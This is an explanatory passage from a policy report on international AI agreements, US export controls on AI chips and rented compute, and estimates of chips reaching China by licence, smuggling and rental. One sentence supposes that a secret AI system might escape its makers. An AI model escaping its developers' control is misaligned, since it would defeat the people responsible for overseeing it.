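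This feeds the suspicion that Sullivan described, that Chinese officials see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. Xi gave the official version in Shanghai when he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) presents the remark as restating a long-standing Chinese objection. An official who thinks runaway AI unlikely could reach this view in good faith, because to him the only certain effect of an American safety proposal is the restriction on China. Trump strengthened the case for suspicion in September 2026 when he said, according to The Straits Times, that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. An American proposal would look less like a trap if it visibly burdened American companies too, but Aalok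 Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. They see a winner-takes-all race that the United States has to win.

### When does keeping the agreement pay?

Suppose that a state has joined and is thinking about a secret training run. Let G be what it gains if nobody detects the run, L what it loses if somebody does, and p the probability of detection. If it cheats, it gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. If it complies, it gains and loses nothing. Compliance is therefore the better choice when

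pL > (1 − p)G

If a state has a 50% chance of being caught developing a secret model, the loss from being caught must exceed the gain from the model to deter it. If the chance is 20%, the loss must exceed four times the gain. For example, if the model is worth 100, the state has an 80% chance of getting it, so its expected gain is 80. The expected loss is greater than that only if the loss from being caught is above 400.

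The formula assumes that a state caught cheating gets nothing from the training run, which may be too optimistic for AI. Inspectors who discover a run after it has finished can't undo it, and the state can copy the weights to a hidden site within hours. If the state keeps the model even when caught, it does better by complying only when pL > G.

| Probability of detection | Loss needed if detection stops the gain | Loss needed if the state keeps the model |
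|---|---|---|
| 90% | more than 0.11 × G | more than 1.11 × G |
| 50% | more than G | more than 2 × G |
| 20% | more than 4 × G | more than 5 × G |
| 5% | more than 19 × G | more than 20 × G |

The difference between the columns is always one G, which hardly matters when detection is unlikely but raises the necessary loss tenfold when detection is very likely. A good verification system therefore has to find a forbidden run early enough to stop it.

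For a known penalty, the condition requires the detection rate p to be greater than G/(G + L). North Korea already lives under heavy sanctions. If the worst that other states could still do to it were worth a quarter of what it would gain from violating the agreement, they would have to detect more than 80 per cent of its violations to deter it. For a state that depends on foreign chips and investment, L might be four times G, and a detection rate just above 20 per cent would be enough. These figures assume that other states would impose the loss, which they might not do. If nobody believes the threat, L is small for every state.

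The model has only one round, so it leaves out risks that a cheating state would face over time. A state that cheats for three years against a yearly detection rate of 20 per cent has about a 49 per cent chance of being caught (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49), and a state that values the agreement's future benefits has more to lose than the immediate penalty. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. A provincial government that wants the investment, or a company that wants the AI model, may cheat against the wishes of the national government, and a penalty on the whole country may not deter them.

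The largest gap is that nobody knows G, the gain from a successful secret run. If Mehta's policymakers are right that the winner takes everything, G could exceed any penalty that other states can impose. Scott Kennedy, also of CSIS, says that the Chinese see several races rather than one, and that China concentrates on using AI across its economy. On that view, the gain from one forbidden model is modest. A government that doubts the more dramatic forecasts about AI may therefore be hard to recruit into an agreement but fairly easy to keep in it. Fear of losing control also lowers G, because a secret system that might escape its makers is worth less to them.

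### Four offers

The simplest offer is equal limits on both sides, which would mainly affect China. Beijing might accept a ceiling on training runs, since that would let its companies catch up, but would probably refuse a freeze on chips. A ceiling would barely constrain Russia, which has no developer near it, so Moscow could sign to gain a say in the negotiations. North Korea wouldn't have to give up any training runs either, but it would have to admit inspectors and would get nothing in return. A state with no developers would lose only the option of developing such models later, or some income if foreign companies had planned to train there. It may still object to a rule that two large powers wrote about a technology they already have.

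Belfield's proposal gives such states something in return. Its model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that lack approved safeguards, meaning checks against misuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps to set those safeguards, inspects nuclear sites and promotes civilian nuclear power. Belfield combines four institutions for AI:

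- **Domestic regulation** would oblige companies to notify their government before very large training runs, protect their models against theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests.
- **An International AI Agency** would harmonise these national rules, monitor whether states and companies followed them, and spread access to the technology.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement** would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.
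- **A joint project** between the United States, its allies and private companies would gradually take over the largest training runs.

Chips are the reward at every stage. Belfield thinks they make a good reward because they go out of date so quickly that a state can't stockpile enough to do without new supplies. A state that cheats loses every later generation of chips, so L in the compliance condition is large and keeps growing. Supply is also concentrated. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control, but between one and three for many steps in making AI chips.

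The bargain best suits a state with no AI developers, since it needs foreign chips and has few secrets to protect. Members would also have a reason to refuse chips to any "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by ignoring safety rules. Belfield concedes that the arrangement could seem as unfair as the NPT, which allows only some states to have nuclear weapons. He thinks big chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent the conditions. Xi's warning in Shanghai against "new historical injustice in AI" appeals to this kind of grievance.

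The offer is weaker for China. In September 2024, Belfield himself thought an International AI Agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger at the export controls and allied fears of espionage. He argued that his agreement would at least be less harsh than controls that simply deny chips, because it gives China a way to earn them. But the better Huawei's chips become, the less China will concede to get Nvidia's, and Chinese officials would have to trust that the certificate would not depend on the state of the trade talks. Russia and North Korea would like the chips, but the United States embargoes both for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons. Passing an AI inspection would not resolve those disputes, so it's hard to see Washington supplying the chips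 in return.

A coalition can also try to put states that stay out at a disadvantage. Belfield's joint project would do something like this, since chipmakers might in time sell their best products first, or only, to the project. He would exclude adversaries because of the risk of theft, but suggests other ways to reassure them. An American president would find it harder to plan a surprise move with AI if several allies and companies had to know about it. The project could also tell outsiders when a training run would start and how much compute it would use, and could even admit inspectors. However, Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions, so the presence of Dutch or Japanese partners would reassure Beijing less.

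The effect of exclusion depends on what a state needs from the members. China has its own developers, a large home market and its own club, WAICO. Russia has already lost most of its access to Western technology and can turn to China for a substitute. North Korea would hardly be affected. The pressure would fall mainly on states with no developers, and even they may be able to put off the choice, as Kazakhstan has done by joining both camps. A coalition would therefore be most effective against the states whose absence matters least to a limit on training, though it could close off places where a developer might move.

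A narrow first deal requires much less. A government that conceals an AI incident gains little beyond avoiding embarrassment, so a modest penalty may be enough to deter concealment, and no government has to admit inspectors. China has already accepted two narrow measures, the statement on nuclear weapons in 2024 and the incident channel in 2026. Nuclear command is also the only subject on which Russia's signature would matter as much as China's. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the American, Russian and Chinese presidents have since promised a dialogue on nuclear risks that could take up AI. North Korea also has nuclear weapons, but it is not part of any comparable talks where the subject could be raised.

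Outsiders could hardly detect a breach of a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. The chance of detection, p, is therefore close to zero, and the compliance condition fails for any real gain from cheating, however severe the penalty. Governments will keep such a promise only if they would keep a human in charge anyway, because they too fear a machine's mistake. The promise can still be useful if it gives officials practice at talking about AI. States with no AI developers have little part in a nuclear promise, but they could be victims of an AI incident and would get no warning from a channel that connects only Washington and Beijing.

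## How do export controls limit access to chips and rented computing power?

Chips can serve as a reward or a penalty in an agreement only if somebody can withhold them. The United States already withholds some under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's speed, the destination country, and the receiving company and its owner. Another rule applies these tests to many chips that never pass through the United States.

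A company that needs a licence to export chips can still export them if BIS grants one. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS rejects nearly every application. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each application and may approve it. One of the main American changes of 2026 moved a class of chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

### Measuring a chip

Entry 3A090 on the American control list covers advanced AI chips and sorts them mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

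TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The 2 is there because that makes two arithmetic operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Nvidia's published speeds already count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the 2 drops out. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

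989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but each number is half as long, so the TPP stays the same. A manufacturer therefore can't lower a chip's rating by designing it for shorter numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the strictest part of the entry, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls there if its performance density (its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a designer could avoid the strictest controls by dividing one fast processor into several slower ones and wiring them together in a server.

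### Destination and recipient

Licence applications for the 22 countries of Group D:5 and for Macau usually face a presumption of denial. Group D:5 was drawn up for arms embargoes, so it fits AI policy loosely. Its members include Haiti, Eritrea and the Central African Republic, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In 2023 BIS widened the licence requirement to 43 countries, mostly to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Malaysia and Singapore were not among those countries, so Aolani could plan its Malaysian cluster without a licence.

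The Biden administration moved the licence requirement for companies with a D:5 parent, wherever they are located, into a new worldwide rule, which the Trump administration then announced it would not enforce. In 2025, this left some exporters unsure whether they could sell to Chinese-owned companies outside China without a licence. BIS said in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that they still needed one, because the requirement predated the worldwide rule. For the time being, the guidance did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

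The Entity List, a US trade blacklist, now includes Megaspeed. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* explains that its licence requirement covers any goods, software or technology under American export rules, and that BIS denies applications by default. Other business with a listed company remains lawful. The limits of a listing can be unclear. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Chris McGuire noticed the Megaspeed listing lacked the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods. A BIS spokesman replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip came from.

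A blacklisted company can also get around the restrictions by buying through a new subsidiary. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but in November it suspended this rule for a year (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). It has since prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to a digest of official notices on the page of PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025).

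### Goods made outside the United States

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a server company may assemble them in a third country. American export controls can still cover these goods under two rules. The "de minimis" rule covers a foreign product if American components make up at least 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for destinations under heavier sanctions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. The foreign direct product rule can cover a product with no American content if it was made using American technology or software, or equipment of American design, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. Advanced chip factories all use American design software or machines, so this rule covers practically every advanced AI chip that a Chinese company might order from TSMC.

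A state that can't buy chips may try to make them, so Washington also restricts chipmaking equipment, though it can do much less alone in this area. American companies lead in several kinds of machine, such as those that deposit and etch thin layers of material, but they don't make the lithography scanners that print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced scanners, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Its only serious competitors in older scanners, Nikon and Canon, are Japanese, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes directly with American firms in other machines. If only American companies stopped selling, Chinese factories could keep buying scanners from ASML and replace some American tools with Japanese ones.

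In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking equipment bound for certain Chinese factories if it contained any American chip, however small the chip's share of the equipment's value. Exporters had to presume that the equipment contained one. As written, the rule covered almost every relevant machine in the world, but BIS exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. This left decisions about ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales largely to the Dutch and Japanese governments.

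In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer. After American pressure, the government did not renew the licence when it expired in 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine. In September 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for the more advanced of the older scanners too, and it added more models a year later. Japan put 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment under licence in July 2023. Neither government's rule mentions China, though both had China in mind. Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in June 2025. Controls are costly for these governments. ASML, for example, still expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. Scanners also need regular maintenance, so a government that agrees to stop new sales may still disagree with Washington about servicing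 the machines already in China.

### From a chip ban to a world map

The United States first imposed export controls on AI chips in October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. The original rules covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which calculated at full speed but had slower connections. The 2023 revision dropped connection speed as a criterion and added performance density, according to Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400 but a lot of fast memory, making it weak for training but quite good for running finished models. The Trump administration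 required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to grant them that summer.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Companies in 18 allied countries could have imported without limit, while applications to export to arms-embargoed countries would have faced a presumption of denial. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) reports a default allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for each remaining country. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so each allocation equalled about 50,000 H100s. Aolani's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s, each more than twice as fast as an H100, would have exceeded Malaysia's allocation. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.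 For the next year and a half, the United States limited who could own chips much more clearly than who could use them.

### The exception for the H200

On 15 January 2026 the Trump administration loosened controls on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved export license applications from presumed denial to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its own memory, and it often determines how fast a finished model runs.

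| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The ceiling is just above the MI325X, and the bureau gives the H200 and MI325X as its examples, so the limits probably started from a list of products rather than a judgement about which capabilities were dangerous.

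An exporter must meet several conditions to qualify for the easier review:

- **Supply.** The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of its shipments to American customers for use at home. If Nvidia had delivered 400,000 H200s to such customers, it could send at most 200,000 to China.
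- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must confirm the specifications there before export. It may test a sample from each batch.
- **Customer checks.** The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. The applicant must list remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela.

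The easier policy of case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so Nvidia must bring chips from Taiwan to America before sending them to China. It also applies only to users located in China or Macau. An H200 for ByteDance's data centre in Beijing gets case-by-case review, while the same chip for its office in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial. It's hard to find a security reason for this, since BIS is unlikely to find a building in Beijing easier to inspect than one in Singapore.

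The conditions also require the exporter to vouch for the conduct of a Chinese company that American officials can't easily visit. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. It can check American sales figures and laboratory results at home, but it would find it much harder to tell whether a cloud company in Shanghai turns away a forbidden customer.

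### Renting instead of buying

None of these rules clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting computing power. BIS had long advised that a provider of computing capacity does not export anything to its customer, since the customer receives no chip, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this gap to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the leading importers of AI chips.

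BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026 and put it into force on publication three days later. Its stated aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, is to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The main new provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies with a D:5 or Macau parent access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved:

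12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, rounds this to 750. About 330 B200s would also reach the limit, and Aolani's 36,000 would be more than 100 times the limit. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule had a larger exemption for small orders, at 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

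A customer renting 750 H100s, just under the new limit, can perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days if the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed. That is about a quarter of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, which the customer would take a little over a year to reach. The limit leaves room for research and for running finished models, but not for training a model near the frontier at a competitive pace.

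The limit applies across "linked data centres", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites whose networks let them operate as one pool, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between such sites. A Chinese company can't safely use an intermediary either, because BIS also counts computing power rented to a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer uses it to train models for a company with a D:5 parent. This makes suppliers responsible for knowing their customers' customers. If a data centre can't or won't explain who owns its tenants, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use.

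The rules exempt any amount of computing power that a data centre provides for a "commercial recommender system", software that only ranks or suggests products or content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on such a system. It ends if the same chips are used to train a language model, but an outside observer would have trouble detecting the change by looking at the building or its electricity bill.

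### Can American law control a rental?

The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If an operator starts renting above the limit to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence even though no chip moves. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one.

This may stretch the law too far. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud services, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The bill has passed the House of Representatives, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but has not become law. In BIS's defence, American law has long allowed it to control the end use of exported goods, and a supplier who ships chips to a data centre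 knowing that ByteDance will rent them has exported goods. That argument is much weaker for an operator who bought its chips lawfully two years ago and has just rented them to a new customer.

BIS also maintains that some rentals were already illegal. Since 2023 the rules have required a licence for chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now interprets this phrase to include a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Under this interpretation, the supplier of a site that ByteDance mainly used may have needed a licence all along. A company that relied on the older cloud advice could reasonably feel misled, and governments such as Malaysia's have reason to wonder which other existing arrangements BIS may reinterpret.

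The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever uses them, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with American parents are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports listing the buyers, chip models, quantities and destinations. According to National Law Review, BIS will consider the quality of each country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement when it reviews other applications. These governments can therefore improve their companies' chances of getting a licence by strengthening their controls and cooperating with the United States. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals between pre-approved entities, but other summaries omit the country.

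The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order chips from a foreign factory through a front company. Manufacturers must generally presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip, and BIS removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is from a higher-risk country. The rule can also hurt companies in allied countries. Holland & Knight note that designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorised" and need BIS's individual approval.

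BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The November rule is interim, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

### Three bills in Congress

The administration can change all these rules without Congress, as it did for the H200. On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported that congressional leaders had cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, after the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it. The three bills are likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

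The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. That would change little at first, since the B200, a Blackwell chip, is already above the January limits and Trump has said he opposes selling Blackwells to China. But a later deal with Beijing could not include Blackwells unless Congress agreed. The bill's provisions against remote access could also give the November rule the legal basis it may now lack.

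The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to mandate location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible.

Under the Match Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, American officials would first negotiate tighter limits with key allies, and the administration would then have to impose American controls directly on foreign toolmakers. An earlier version would have banned ASML and similar companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but lawmakers softened the bill to let them do so with American permission. The Netherlands and Japan would still be negotiating under a threat of American action written into law.

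### China's own controls

China has built similar export controls on materials whose supply it dominates. Its Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and in 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced new equipment rules, China banned the sale of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earths, and that October it announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export goods in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips and military AI. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and the metals ban until 27 November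 2026, while the United States suspended its extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries. The April licence requirements stayed in force. Rules from 2021 also let China order companies in its territory not to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified. The United States could then penalise a Chinese data-centre operator for serving a forbidden customer, while China could penalise it for refusing to.

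## How much advanced AI do restricted states obtain anyway?

American rules bar the best AI chips from China, yet Chinese developers release models only a few months behind the leading American ones. They use US-licensed chips, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and Huawei processors, and they learn from other companies' models. Researchers have been able to quantify some of these routes better than others. Nvidia reports its licensed sales in its public accounts, but the high estimate for rented computing power is 13 times the low one.

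### Licensed chips, mostly refused

About a million Nvidia chips, mostly the weakened H800 and H20, reached China legally in 2024, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* by the research institute Epoch AI. Legal sales have since shrunk to very little, and Beijing is responsible for much of the decline.

The US government approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. But Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard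 USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

Nvidia announced the halt on 17 November 2026 and gave no reason. In the three months to late October it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. That was about 2 per cent of the company's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At $25,000 a chip, a typical price in the H100 smuggling cases that Epoch AI has catalogued, $2.4 billion would buy just under 100,000 chips.

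An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the H200s in Hong Kong are equivalent to about 600,000 H100s. That is nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. Part of China's shortage therefore comes from Beijing's own choice to have Chinese companies buy Chinese processors, rather than from American controls.

### Smuggled chips

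Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate of diversion, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers estimated the flow twice, once from chips leaving legitimate supply chains and once from chips sold in China.

For its estimate from the export end, Epoch AI listed public allegations of smuggling from 2024 and 2025, which totalled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for claims that may prove false and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If investigators detect a quarter of smuggled chips, 100,000 known chips imply 400,000 in total, but if they detect 80 per cent, the total is only 125,000. Epoch AI used a median rate of 25 per cent, based partly on tax evasion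 and corporate fraud.

The researchers estimated sales at the Chinese end by multiplying the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. Their median estimate was 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the export end.

The two results support each other less than they seem to, because they use some of the same cases. Epoch AI also acknowledges that averaging the two sets of simulations narrows the range. Earlier work isn't a fully independent check either, because Epoch AI modelled the Chinese market largely on a study by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. That study estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

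According to Epoch AI's figures, China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips could therefore make up anywhere from a fifth to well over half of the country's stock.

Two cases, neither yet proven, account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China, partly by staging dummy servers for an inspection (Avellar and Grunewald 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The indictment concerns $2.5 billion of equipment, but according to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million of servers reached China.

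The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the US government has since blacklisted. Reporters found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's list of allegations includes the missing 50,000 as possible diversion, and would shrink by about 40 per cent without them. The US Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

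In a newer case, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, on 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork, according to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026). The two departments say they have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

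Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts his remark with a Financial Times estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China illicitly in three months of that year. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, about 180,000 would arrive in a full year. Epoch AI's own estimate for 2025 is much higher, at 480,000, because it includes smuggling that Epoch AI assumes the reporters missed.

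Customs records can reveal signs of smuggling even when no one is caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce this kind of gap, because selling controlled chips is legal inside China and importers there have little reason to hide them. But mismatches can also have other causes, such as two customs services classifying the same goods differently. If the whole $3.2 billion difference were AI servers at the prices in the Super Micro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's median, through Malaysia alone.

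### Computing power rented abroad

Cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that it could be anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The estimate starts from the roughly 16 million that the main US cloud companies hold and allows for what American AI developers rent. The upper bound is several times any estimate of the chips inside China, so it mainly reflects how little outsiders know. The calculation leaves out smaller non-American operators such as Aolani, which rents computing power to ByteDance in Malaysia.

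Another approach is to estimate China's total computing power and work out how much of it could be rented. One analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a colleague instead estimated how much computing power Chinese AI services need, and got 2.8 million. The colleague concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. If the first total is roughly right, Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, near the bottom of the blog post's range.

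Forecasts of the damage from November's remote-access rule suggest much larger plans. The investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA. The Malaysian cluster planned for ByteDance would cost about $2.5 billion, so the forecast loss equals the cost of 18 to 25 such clusters in one year. Nvidia expects no loss of revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips, but Chinese tenants would still lose the capacity. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

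The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models which suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The patterns don't show where those chips were located. They may be evidence of smuggling, since Washington bans Blackwell exports to China, but a developer that rented Blackwells in Malaysia would presumably leave the same patterns and may have broken no rule at the time.

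### Huawei's output

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The company aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and expected about $12 billion in AI processor revenue, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Epoch AI rates Huawei's strongest chip at roughly half an H100, so 750,000 950PRs would equal at most about 375,000 H100s, far less than China left in Hong Kong.

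Chip manufacturing and memory both limit how many Ascend AI chips Huawei can produce. SMIC, which manufactures the chips, has no EUV scanners and gets substantially fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes HBM in volume, and that Huawei ships its own brand of HBM without naming a source. Outsiders therefore can't easily calculate how many Ascends Huawei has enough memory to build. According to Inc. Russia, Huawei raised the price of its 950DT model by 60 per cent and blamed scarce components, which suggests a shortage.

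Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. Huawei's output could still rise as its share falls, because Nvidia is growing faster from a much larger base. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's chairman Eric Xu says that Huawei's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China. That is plausible, but Nvidia now sells almost nothing there legally.

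Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting very large numbers of them, and its technology should soon link up to 100,000 in one cluster. Such clusters need a lot of electricity, and TIME counts China's electricity supply as an advantage. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. If each has half the computing power of an H100, 160,000 of them would have about as much as the 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance in Malaysia.

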